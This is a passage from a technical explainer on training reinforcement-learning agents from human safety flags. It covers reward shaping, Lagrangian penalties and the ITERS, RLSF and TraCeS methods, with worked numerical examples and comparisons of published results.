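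Carmel and Katz remark that their method could use potential-based shaping, by adding a term to the reward instead of multiplying it. This can't work if the flags contradict the reward, because the theorem implies that behaviour that was optimal before stays optimal. Adding a term isn't enough to make shaping potential-based, either. Subtracting 3 whenever the robot enters the flower bed also adds a (negative) term, and it works because the robot never gets the 3 back.

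Flags also don't match potentials, because Carmel and Katz's classifier labels a state together with an action, whereas $\Phi$ depends on the state alone. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes an extension to advice about actions, but it keeps the guarantee only if the advice changes how the agent selects actions as well as its reward.

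Potential-based shaping might still help when the flags agree with the reward, though probably less than Carmel and Katz's remark suggests. Klassen's slides show that it changes the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$. For Aurora, the long-run gap in value between keeping its rate and slowing down needlessly would therefore stay as small as it was, and shaping could only make the gap show up earlier in training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with better initial estimates. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that this result carries over to neural networks, which Aurora uses.

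Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any other kind of addition to the reward for moving between states can change the optimal policy in some environment, unless the engineer knows more about the task. This is a good reason for caution if the aim is only to speed up training. But if the flags contradict the reward, the optimal policy has to change, so the engineer can't use an addition that is guaranteed to preserve it.

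### Too weak and too strong

With a perfect classifier, any penalty above 2.439 would make the clean route optimal for the robot. Even a penalty of a million would work, because the clean route never triggers it. In practice, very large penalties cause problems for two reasons.

One problem with a very large penalty is that the agent has to learn by trial and error. Early in training, the robot will blunder into the flower bed many times before it happens to complete the five steps of the clean route. If it is penalised heavily each time, it may learn to stay where it is. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei say that an agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may not learn anything if it is too severe. They add that nobody can work out the right penalty for a desired level of safety without running the training.

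The other reason is false positives. Suppose the classifier also fires, wrongly, on the third step of the clean route. The returns are now

$$\text{short: } 9 - p, \qquad \text{clean: } 6.561 - 0.81p, \qquad \text{staying put: } 0.$$

When the penalty $p$ is below 9, the robot does best by taking the short route across the flower bed. Above 9, it does best by not moving. The clean route becomes better than the short one only when $p$ is above about 12.8, and by then both have negative value. So with one false positive in the wrong place, no penalty makes the robot take the clean route.

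Finding a good penalty gets harder as the number of requirements grows. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) searched for fixed penalties that would enforce three requirements at once. None of its 343 experiments produced an agent that both met the requirements and reliably solved the task.

A fixed penalty may also fail to produce the compromise an engineer wants. Suppose people will tolerate the flower bed in one run out of ten. The best policy within that limit takes the short route 10% of the time, for an average return of about 6.80. But with a fixed penalty below 2.439, the best policy always takes the short route, and with a higher one it always takes the clean route. At exactly 2.439 the routes tie, and the reward doesn't favour the 10% mixture over any other. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties, gives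 a similar mathematical example, in which every fixed penalty leads to a policy that either breaks the limit or gives up more performance than the limit requires.

### Letting the training set the penalty

OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for safer agents, with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be worth the fines. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and keep raising the fine until the car meets it.

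The Lagrangian method automates this. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the fine, and training alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, with $\lambda$ held still. The second compares the policy's expected cost $J_c$ with the limit $d$ and adjusts the fine:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how fast it moves. The maximum stops the fine from turning into a bonus.

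For the robot, let the cost be 1 for crossing the flower bed and let the limit be $d = 0.1$, or one run in ten. Suppose $\lambda$ is currently 2, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the robot crosses in 60% of its runs. The new multiplier is

$$2 + 0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.1) = 2.25.$$

$\lambda$ is still below 2.439, so the short route remains better. If the robot keeps crossing in 60% of runs, the next update raises $\lambda$ to 2.5 and the clean route becomes better.

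Suppose the robot then stops crossing the flower bed altogether. Its cost is now below the limit, so $\lambda$ drops by 0.05 at each update, to 2.45 and then 2.40, where crossing is again the better policy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes this kind of oscillation as inherent to the method. The ordinary update adds up past violations, so the penalty is often still low when violations start and still high after they stop. The paper adds a term to the update for the size of the current violation and another for whether the cost is rising, which reduced the oscillation in its experiments.

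Researchers are still working on the delay. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the update with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to make the penalty change smoothly instead of switching abruptly. If the retraining happens in a simulator, violations do no harm. But the engineer still has to choose when to stop, and an agent saved at the wrong point in the cycle may cross flower beds.

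If the flags agree with the reward and training goes well, the agent stays under the limit without any fine and $\lambda$ can fall to zero, but $\lambda$ has to stay positive when the flags contradict the reward. For the robot it would hover around 2.439, the return the robot gives up each time it avoids the flower bed. A large $\lambda$ late in training is therefore some evidence of a real conflict, although false positives could also produce one.

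### What people still have to decide

A limit is usually easier to discuss than a penalty, because people who have never seen the reward function can understand "one run in ten". But someone still has to choose the limit, along with the step size $\beta$ and a starting value for $\lambda$. Stooke and colleagues also found that tuning depends on the relative sizes of the reward and the cost, and proposed a correction.

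The method also needs a cost function. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints only move the problem, since a badly written cost function can produce an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward can. They reply that a cost function can be learned from human data. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learned one from yes-or-no safety labels and then used the Lagrangian method. In one task, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, with a cost limit of 40. Their agents averaged a return of 24.65 and a cost of 35.08, nearly as good as the best run with the true cost function, which had a return of 26.16 and a cost of 34.19. However, a script generated the labels from the true cost, and Chirra and colleagues assumed that the limit was known.

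A limit on a learned cost limits how often the classifier flags behaviour, whether or not the flags are correct. In the earlier Aurora example, a limit of 1 allowed roughly one needless slowdown in a hundred decisions. A classifier with a 1% false positive rate would use up that allowance even if the agent never slowed down needlessly. Chirra and colleagues found that when labels covered long stretches of behaviour, the learned cost was too high, which can make agents overcautious. Raising the limit to compensate improved performance in the environment where they tried it, but somebody had to choose how far to raise it.

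Setting the limit to zero makes classifier mistakes more damaging. The expected cost can't be negative, so with $d = 0$ the update can raise $\lambda$ but never lower it. If the classifier wrongly fires on the clean route, as in the example above, the fine keeps rising until it passes 9. The robot then stops moving, which meets the limit, and the fine stays above 9.

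## How can a flag on a whole episode be traced to single steps?

Carmel and Katz's labels applied to single state-action pairs, but people often find single actions hard to judge. Gajcin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that speeds up slightly. Hardly anyone could say whether that one change was wrong, or whether a slightly smaller one would have been better, but if the car keeps speeding up for several steps, it is obviously driving dangerously. To judge a single action, a person also needs some idea of what the right one was.

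Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* that segments are easier to judge than single actions or whole trajectories, because people can concentrate on one manoeuvre at a time, such as parking or crossing an intersection. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a compromise in which people judge single steps but see several from the same episode together for context.

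With some faults, no single step is wrong. A shop can reasonably order stock on any given day, but if it orders six times in a week it may spend too much on deliveries.

### One flag and 500 suspects

Training needs a reward or cost at every step, but a flag on a 500-step episode is a single yes or no, so credit assignment is hard.

The simplest assumption is that people flag an episode exactly when it contains at least one bad step. Learning from such labels is called multiple-instance learning, and *SafeMIL* (2025) applies it to learning safe behaviour from recorded trajectories. Under this assumption, an unflagged episode has no bad steps. A flagged episode has at least one, but the flag doesn't show which steps are bad, so an episode of 500 steps has $2^{500}-1$ possible sets of bad steps.

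A model can also predict the flags perfectly but identify the wrong steps. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, points out that mislabelling single items in a group often leaves the group's label unchanged. Suppose Aurora always accelerates sharply just before a needless slowdown. A classifier that detects the acceleration would label every episode correctly, but retraining with it would penalise the wrong action. Testing the classifier on new flagged episodes wouldn't reveal the mistake.

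### Asking the person what mattered

Gajcin and colleagues' method, ITERS (short for iterative reward shaping), gets more information out of each flag by asking for an explanation. In each round, the agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps and the user sees its ten best-scoring episodes. The user marks where a bad stretch starts and ends, and can explain the mark in one of three ways:

- **By feature.** The user names a part of the state that mattered, such as the car's speed.
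- **By action.** The user names the actions that mattered, such as steering into another lane.
- **By rule.** The user writes a simple condition, such as more than a certain number of speed changes within the stretch.

The program then makes 10,000 variants of each marked stretch. It keeps whatever the user called important roughly the same, such as the speed, and randomises everything else. If the user gave a rule, the program generates random stretches that satisfy it.

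The quality of this augmentation depends on the user's explanation. Suppose a user marks a burst of lane changes and names only the car's sideways position. The program will randomise the positions of the other cars and label every variant as bad, including some in which changing lanes was the only way to avoid a crash.

A neural network learns from these variants to predict how many times the user has marked a stretch. It starts with stretches from an agent trained on the original reward, all with a count of 0. Each time the user marks similar behaviour in a later round, the count goes up by 1. The penalty therefore grows as long as the user keeps marking the behaviour, much like the rising penalty in the Lagrangian method, except that these counts never go down.

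The formula in Gajcin and colleagues' paper has the wrong sign. It adds the network's prediction to the reward, multiplied by a positive weight $\lambda$, which would pay the agent for behaviour that people marked as bad. The text calls the term a penalty, so the prediction has to be subtracted:

$$r_t = R_{\text{env}}(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, R_s(\text{the most recent steps, up to } t),$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the original reward and $R_s$ is the predicted number of marks.

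ITERS penalises the agent when its recent steps resemble a marked stretch, without identifying which step was to blame. Ordinary reinforcement learning then lowers the estimated value of the actions that led to the penalty. This is reasonable for faults like ordering too often, which no single step causes. But the agent can't always observe what it is being penalised for. In the inventory task below, it observes only its current stock, so it can't tell whether it has already ordered five times this week. It can learn to order less often in general, but not to stop after the fifth order.

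Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS with a simulated user in three environments:

| | GridWorld | Highway | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal on a 5×5 grid | Drive on a four-lane road without crashing | Buy and sell stock for 14 days |
| Missing from the reward | A penalty for turning | A penalty for changing lanes | The cost of deliveries |
| What the user marked | Four turns in a row, ending where they began | More than two lane changes in five steps | More than five orders in seven days |
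| Explanation | The turning actions | The car's sideways position | The rule itself |
| Values of $\lambda$ tried | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Best $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average number of marks | 3 | 123.33 | 4.34 |

In GridWorld, the original reward penalised the agent for stepping forward but not for turning, so it spun on the spot and never reached the goal. In GridWorld and the inventory task, ITERS agents with the best $\lambda$ performed about as well as agents trained on the correct reward. On the highway, ITERS agents with the best $\lambda$ changed lanes about as rarely as agents trained on the correct reward.

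The right $\lambda$ varied a lot between tasks. A value of 0.5 worked best for inventory but was too weak to reduce lane changes on the highway within 50 rounds. In GridWorld, 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues think the higher value discouraged good behaviour too, because it made the penalty large for every action.

Each of the three or four marks came with a correct explanation and was turned into 10,000 training examples, so the number of marks understates what the user had to supply. In the inventory task, the explanation was the complete rule, and a user who can write that down could have put it straight into the reward. The highway task, which took about 123 marks, is probably a better guide to the effort involved, because its explanation named a feature without giving the limit on lane changes. A person who only senses that something is wrong with the driving might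 not be able to name the feature either.

### Giving every step its segment's label

RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), the method of Chirra and colleagues, does not use explanations. An evaluator watches a whole trajectory, then goes through it segment by segment and flags each segment that contains at least one unsafe step. Chirra and colleagues chose this strict rule because they expected people to be less consistent if they had to decide how many unsafe steps were too many.

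Let $p_t$ be the estimated probability that the state-action pair at step $t$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all of its steps are, so its probability of being safe is the product $\prod_t p_t$. Writing $y = 1$ for an unflagged segment and $y = 0$ for a flagged one, the natural loss to minimise is

$$L = -\,y \sum_t \log p_t \;-\; (1-y)\,\log\Big(1 - \prod_t p_t\Big).$$

The product becomes very small in long segments. If an untrained network gives every step a 0.5 probability of being safe, a 500-step segment's probability of being safe is about $3 \times 10^{-151}$. Even at 0.99 per step, it is only 0.7%. When Chirra and colleagues tried to train on this loss directly, the gradients (the values used to update the network) either exploded or vanished.

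Their solution is to replace $1 - \prod_t p_t$ with $\prod_t (1 - p_t)$. The first expression is the probability that at least one step is unsafe, and the second is the probability that every step is. The logarithm then turns the product into a sum, which gives the surrogate loss

$$L_{\text{sur}} = -\sum_t \big[\, y \log p_t + (1-y) \log(1-p_t) \,\big].$$

This surrogate is the standard loss for a binary classifier, with each step given the label of its segment. It is never smaller than the original loss, because "every step is unsafe" can't be more likely than "at least one step is unsafe". Minimising the surrogate therefore lowers an upper bound on the original loss.

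The drawback is that harmless steps in flagged segments get the wrong label. Suppose a harmless step, such as braking hard, turns up in 30 unsafe segments and 10 safe ones, because cars tend to brake when they are already in trouble. Its share of the loss is

$$-10 \log p - 30 \log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $10/p = 30/(1-p)$, so $p = 10/40 = 0.25$. In general, the best estimate for a step is the fraction of its appearances that were in safe segments. RLSF gives a cost of 1 to any step with an estimate below 0.5, so it wrongly treats braking as unsafe.

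If the labels are right, an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so it scores 0 and always gets a cost. Errors can therefore only make the estimated cost too high. Chirra and colleagues use this to prove that any policy whose estimated cost stays under the limit also has a true cost under the limit.

The guarantee assumes that every state-action pair appears somewhere in the feedback and that the labels are correct. Full coverage is impossible for a robot with continuous sensor readings, so the neural network has to generalise to pairs that are missing from the feedback. Labels can also be wrong. If an unsafe step appears in 40 segments and the evaluator fails to flag 21 of them, the step scores $21/40 = 0.525$ and the agent receives no penalty for it.

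People may well be this inconsistent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that evaluators watching agents play simple games rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different moments. Yes-or-no safety flags might be steadier than ratings, but Chirra and colleagues can't tell whether they are, because a script produced all of their labels.

### How long should a segment be?

The overestimate gets worse as segments get longer. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others. For a harmless step in a 20-step segment, the chance that the other 19 steps are all safe is $0.99^{19} \approx 0.83$. The step therefore scores 0.83, and RLSF correctly counts it as safe. In a 500-step segment, the same step scores less than 0.01. Once segments reach 70 steps, RLSF counts every harmless step as unsafe. Real mistakes tend to cluster in particular episodes, which leaves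 more episodes clean, but the example shows how quickly the method can break down when an agent misbehaves often.

Chirra and colleagues had this problem in their driving scenarios, where an untrained driver was so unsafe that an evaluator would have had to flag every long segment. They used single-step segments there and in the four obstacle tasks, where collisions are very brief. One of these obstacle tasks produced the result in the previous section, in which an RLSF agent reached its goal nearly as well as one with the true cost. The script labelled every step of about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps each, nearly 8 million labels in all. With longer segments in that task, the overestimate grew and performance dropped significantly.

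In the other seven tasks, each episode got a single label. The limit on the cost was zero, and the violation rate is the number of violations divided by the length of the episode:

| Task | Episodes labelled | Return, RLSF | Return, true cost | Violation rate, RLSF | Violation rate, true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 9.4 | 14.3 | 0.54% | 0.84% |
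| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 2,113 | 2,787 | 0.06% | 0.42% |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% | 0.16% |

In the Circle tasks, a robot has to drive round a circle without crossing two boundaries. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simulated running robots with a speed limit. The RLSF figures are averages over six runs, while the true-cost figures come from the best run, so the table makes RLSF look a little worse than it is. RLSF's return on Car Circle was still about a third lower, and the overestimate was also relatively large on that task.

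These results are much better than the 1% example would suggest for episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps, probably because an improving agent soon produces many clean episodes, which show which steps are harmless. Chirra and colleagues also used the cost learned in Point Circle to train a different robot that is much harder to control. It got a lower return than it did when trained with the true cost (2.00 compared with 2.69), but had fewer violations.

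But overcaution can also sustain itself. If the learned cost of a situation is too high, the agent avoids it, so the evaluator never sees the clean episodes that would correct the estimate. A cost that is too low does get corrected, because the agent enters the situation and the evaluator flags the episodes. Chirra and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason agents became too cautious when training kept only about the last two rounds of feedback.

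Du and colleagues studied segment length mathematically. In their model, a person gives each segment a thumbs up or down at random, with thumbs up more likely when the segment's total reward is higher. An episode has $H$ steps with rewards of at most $r_{\max}$, divided into $m$ equal segments. The total reward that the agent misses out on while learning then includes the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right).$$

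If $H r_{\max} = 10$, this factor is about 148 for one segment, 2.7 for five and 1.6 for ten, so the first few cuts help most. In a long segment, the total score can be so high or low that the person almost always gives the same answer, which reveals very little about the individual steps. Du and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this exponential dependence. If people give the segment's total score instead of a thumbs up or down, the number of segments hardly matters.

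*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to large state spaces and to segments of different lengths. The guarantee was best when all segments were the same length. Neither analysis accounts for how hard segments are to judge, and the manoeuvres that Du and colleagues expect people to judge easily, such as parking, vary in length. In this model, good steps can also make up for bad ones, which RLSF's rule doesn't allow. The exact factor therefore doesn't apply to RLSF, but the reason for preferring shorter segments does.

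### Tracking the chance that a run is still acceptable

RLSF needs to know the limit on the cost. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, ICML 2026) is designed for cases where people have a tolerance that nobody has written down. Its example is a car leaving its lane, which is fine if the car is going slowly and avoiding a pothole, but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A person watching the run can still accept or reject it.

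TraCeS assumes that a violation can't be undone. If a run is unacceptable by step 40, nothing the agent does later will make it acceptable again. The chance that the run is still acceptable can therefore only fall or stay the same. Call this chance $P_t$ after step $t$. A neural network goes through the run and gives each step a factor $q_t$ between 0 and 1, so that

$$P_t = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_t, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q_t = \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}} \quad (P_0 = 1).$$

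A factor near 1 means the step barely changed the chance, and a factor near 0 means the step reduced it to almost zero. The cost of a step is $-\log q_t$.

Suppose a run has three steps, with factors 0.99, 0.98 and 0.2:

| Step | Factor | Chance that the run is still acceptable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.970 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.194 | 1.609 |

The costs add up to 1.64, which is $-\log 0.194$, and the third step accounts for 98% of the total. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum of costs, which is the form required for constrained reinforcement learning.

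The engineer still has to choose what share of runs should be acceptable. Low and colleagues use 90%, which corresponds to a limit of $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$ on the average total cost, and then train with the Lagrangian method. This limit is stricter than the 90% target. For example, if nine runs are certainly acceptable and the tenth is the one in the table, the average chance of a run being acceptable is 0.92, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.164, which is over the limit. Their method is therefore cautious, as RLSF is, though for a different reason.

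Low and colleagues train the network on a loss that keeps the product, the kind that Chirra and colleagues had to abandon. To keep the numbers manageable, they work with logarithms and don't let the logarithm for any single step go below −7. The network also carries a short summary of the run so far. The factor for each step depends on this summary and on the current state and action, and the policy receives the summary too. An agent in ITERS's inventory task could use a similar summary to track how often it had ordered.

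Most of the experiments used more than one label per run. The longer tasks had a label every 20 steps, so a single "labelled trajectory" of 1,000 steps had 50 labels. Since violations are permanent, a person would only need to identify the first bad checkpoint, but that still means saying roughly when the run went wrong. Low and colleagues also tried a single label at the end of each run, with 5,000 labelled runs. Two of the four tasks stayed under the hidden limit of 25 on the true cost, one went slightly over at 26.6, and HalfCheetah reached 50.8.

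In these benchmarks each bad step has a true cost of 1, and a run becomes unacceptable only when the total passes 25. Low and colleagues found that the learned cost tends to peak around that point. This is correct given the labels, but earlier bad steps can get a learned cost near zero, so an agent could learn to take up to 25 bad steps and then stop. That is fine if people really do tolerate 25 bad steps, but not if they dislike every one and only object at the twenty-sixth.

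### How TraCeS compares with RLSF

Low and colleagues compared the two methods on eight tasks, five of which are shown here. Costs are averages and should be at most 25.

| Task | Reward, RLSF | Reward, TraCeS | Cost, RLSF | Cost, TraCeS | Labelled runs, RLSF | Labelled runs, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 41.9 | 43.2 | 1.6 | 16.2 | 3,244 | 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 2.6 | 19.8 | 3,422 | 5,465 |
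| CarCircle1 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 33.8 | 11.3 | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| Ant | 2,221 | 2,885 | 5.8 | 19.5 | 9,036 | 4,657 |
| Walker2d | 2,798 | 2,211 | 0.3 | 24.1 | 15,227 | 5,735 |

TraCeS stayed under the cost limit on all eight tasks and usually needed fewer labels than RLSF. On the two PointCircle tasks, RLSF needed fewer labels and had far lower costs, with only slightly lower rewards. When Low and colleagues capped TraCeS at 3,000 labelled runs on PointCircle1, its reward fell to 40.6, a little below RLSF's. On Walker2d, RLSF had a higher reward and a lower cost but used nearly three times as many labels. On Ant, both methods earned less than the 3,313 reward of an agent given the true cost.

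RLSF's very low costs look like overcaution from its biased estimates, but the labels may have contributed. RLSF assumes that a safe segment has no unsafe steps, yet it received the same kind of labels as TraCeS, which counted a run with 20 bad steps as acceptable. Once a run had passed the limit of 25 bad steps, every later checkpoint counted as a violation, even if the agent was doing nothing wrong by then. On the other hand, RLSF was given the limit and TraCeS wasn't.

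The label counts cover only the labels collected during policy training, but both methods had already learned from an existing set of labelled runs. Low and colleagues repeated four of the TraCeS experiments without this earlier training, and the agents stayed under the limit on average but earned less reward. With only 1,000 labelled runs, TraCeS also kept its average cost under 25 on all twelve tasks in the wider study, though results on some tasks varied a lot. On PointCircle2, the average was 22.1 with a standard deviation of 17.7 across training runs, so some of the trained agents were probably well over 25.

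### Human labels and wrong labels

TraCeS is the only one of these three methods with a test on human labels. A person watched HalfCheetah and rejected a run if the robot fell over within 150 steps. Low and colleagues switched off the ordinary reward, so the agent learned only from these judgements. They trained an agent three times with each method, using a different random seed and 100 labelled runs each time. The person then judged ten new runs from each trained agent without knowing which method had produced them.

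TraCeS agents stayed upright in 20 of these 30 runs (66.7%), RLSF agents in 15 of 30 (50%), and agents from a simpler method in 10 of 30 (33.3%). The five-run difference between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be luck. The study shows that TraCeS can learn something from 100 human labels, but falling over is a very clear fault. People would probably disagree much more about whether there was a good enough reason for a car to leave its lane.

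Low and colleagues also tested wrong labels by flipping a share of them at random, again with 1,000 labelled runs. They describe TraCeS as robust to moderate noise, which fits three of the four tasks. In the fourth, Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the cost rose from 18.0 with clean labels to 33.9 with 5% of them flipped and 49.0 with 20%. At 20%, two of the other three tasks also went slightly over the limit, and their rewards fell by about a fifth and more than a third. Random flips are also a somewhat easier test than consistent mistakes, because they partly cancel out over many labels, whereas adding labels won't correct for a reviewer who always misses the same fault.

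Low and colleagues list several ways TraCeS can fail. The agent can behave unsafely during training, before the estimates and the policy settle. TraCeS also inherits the Lagrangian method's sensitivity to its settings. It assumes that people's standards stay reasonably consistent. If reviewers become stricter over time, the estimates may need recalibrating.

### Finding causes

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method for fixed sets of recordings, where nobody can ask for more labels. Each unsafe run ends when a supervisor stops it. After each step, a model predicts how likely the run is to be stopped, and the step's cost is the change in that prediction.

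Suppose the predictions over four steps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90, and the supervisor then stops the run. The first three costs are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50. The last is 0.30 plus a correction of 0.10, which brings the total to 1. The intermediate predictions cancel when the costs are added, as the potentials did in potential-based shaping, so the total for each run is always right, however inaccurate the model is. Only the split between steps can be wrong. A step that makes a stop less likely, such as swerving away from another car, can have a negative cost. TraCeS can't give this kind of credit because its factors never exceed 1.

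This reduced violations to about a fifth in simulated highway driving and a robot arm task, where an automatic check replaced the supervisor. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the model finds statistical associations, so it identifies risky situations and not necessarily the actions that caused the harm. If most stopped runs involve heavy traffic, the prediction will jump when the car enters heavy traffic, and that step will be assigned the cost even if the real mistake was following too closely a moment later.

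RLSF and TraCeS have the same weakness, since they also judge a step by how often it appears in rejected runs. With a simulator, engineers could test a suspect step by restarting the run just before it, changing the action, and seeing whether people still flag the result. None of these methods includes such a check. It would require extra labels, but it could distinguish the braking from whatever made it necessary.

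## How many flags are needed, and what should people be shown?

The time people spend on labels depends heavily on how rare the bad behaviour is. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, worked out a formula for it after watching agents learn Atari games, stopping the actions they considered catastrophic, and training a classifier to take over from them. The human time $C$ is

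$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person spends on one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations they go through for each bad one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of bad examples the classifier needs.

In Pong, the forbidden behaviour was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. Each observation took 0.8 seconds, one in 166 was bad, and 120 bad examples were enough. That makes 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

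### Why rare mistakes cost so much

The Pong agent soon learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, and then tried to go there only about once in 100,000 observations. If Saunders and colleagues had started with an agent like that, the concept would have been no harder to learn. But collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break.

The other two factors can't make up for the 600-fold increase in $\rho$ in this example. Saunders and colleagues put the fastest possible human judgement at about 0.1 seconds, which would still leave 14 days of work. A classifier that needs half as many bad examples halves the time.

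The same arithmetic applies to recordings. Carmel and Katz used about 22,000 labelled pairs for Aurora, half of them undesirable. At 0.8 seconds each, a person could label them in about five hours. But if only one decision in a hundred were a needless slowdown, finding 11,000 of them would mean reviewing 1.1 million decisions, which would take 244 hours. Judging thirty network readings probably also takes longer than judging a frame of Pong.

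Flags also take longer to collect as the method succeeds. If retraining removes 90% of the bad behaviour, finding the same number of new examples takes ten times as long. Checking the result is slow too. To be 95% confident that an agent errs less than once in 100,000 decisions, someone would have to review about 300,000 random decisions and find no errors, which takes 67 hours at Pong speed.

Making the agent misbehave more often while people are labelling can reduce $\rho$. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively early on, or that have learned in a simulator to seek out catastrophes. They also warn that an agent that learns quickly can increase the human time needed, because it stops making mistakes before people have seen enough of them. This is another reason to record agents during training, as Carmel and Katz did for Aurora and Snake.

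Collecting extra bad examples makes a classifier overestimate the chance that a decision is bad. Suppose half the examples in its training set are bad, and it gives some decision a 90% chance of being bad. If only 1% of the agent's real decisions are bad, the correct probability is about 8%. Engineers can adjust for this if they know the real rate, but to estimate it they need a random sample of the agent's decisions.

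### Choosing recordings

**Random choice** is the simplest way to pick which runs to show people, and it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent misbehaves. But if one run in a thousand is bad, a reviewer will watch about a thousand runs for each flag.

**Showing the most uncertain runs** should make each answer more informative. One measure of a classifier's uncertainty is entropy. If the classifier gives a step a probability $p$ of being safe, its entropy is

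$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero when the classifier is certain. Chirra and colleagues tested a version that ranks runs by their average entropy per step. The average can hide a single doubtful step. A 1,000-step run with one step at 0.5 and the rest at 0.99 averages 0.057, while a run with every step at 0.95 averages 0.199 and gets shown first.

A more serious problem is that the classifier can be confidently wrong. If it gives a new kind of bad behaviour a high probability of being safe, the entropy is low, so nobody sees the recording. The usual remedy is to train several networks and show people the runs on which they disagree, but this multiplies the computation needed for training.

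**Showing what nobody has seen before** avoids relying on the classifier's confidence. This is the rule in RLSF, which learns a cost from flags on segments. Sensor readings rarely repeat exactly, so RLSF groups similar states by giving each state $s$ a code,

$$\phi(s) = \text{sign}(As),$$

where $A$ is a fixed random matrix. The code is a string of plus and minus signs, and a longer string makes finer distinctions. A state is novel if its code has never appeared in the feedback so far, and a run is novel if it contains at least a set number of novel states. (The pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round and would select familiar states.) The evaluator sees every novel run, so the number of questions falls by itself as the agent runs out of new situations.

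Chirra and colleagues compared this novelty rule, which selected about 1,950 runs for feedback on average, with random and entropy-based selection at a budget of 2,000. Entropy-based selection did better than random selection, and asking more questions early did better than spreading them evenly. The novelty rule did better than all of these combinations, though each result is an average over only three training runs. In a separate test, the classifier was less accurate on novel runs than on familiar ones, which supports the idea behind the rule.

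But the rule depends only on states, not actions. Suppose reviewers have seen Aurora keep its rate on an idle network. If it later slows down in the same state, the rule gives no reason to show them the slowdown, because the state isn't new. Chirra and colleagues tried counting state-action pairs instead, but performance got worse. The code for a state also keeps only the signs of its readings, so doubling every reading doesn't change the code. Engineers can't set the number of questions directly, and it ranged from about 650 runs on one task to 7,900 on another.

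**Showing the widest spread of estimated cost** is the rule in TraCeS, which learns from judgements on whole runs or on the run so far. Its network predicts a distribution for each step's cost $c_t$ instead of a single value. TraCeS then ranks runs by the standard deviation of the total cost divided by its mean:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \text{Var}(c_t)}}{\sum_t \text{E}(c_t)}.$$

Because the rule divides the standard deviation by the estimated cost, it can favour runs that are almost certainly acceptable. Suppose one run has an estimated cost of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and another has an estimated cost of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first has roughly a 50% chance of being acceptable and the second about 99%, but their ratios are 0.5 and 1, so the rule shows people the second run first. This is useful if the network has underestimated that run's cost, but otherwise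 it wastes a label.

The ratio is also higher for runs in which a few steps account for most of the cost. If one step accounts for all of it, with a standard deviation equal to its mean, the ratio is 1. If the cost is split equally among 100 such steps, the ratio is 0.1, because their independent errors partly cancel out. A fault that builds up gradually, such as a shop ordering too often, would therefore tend to get a low priority.

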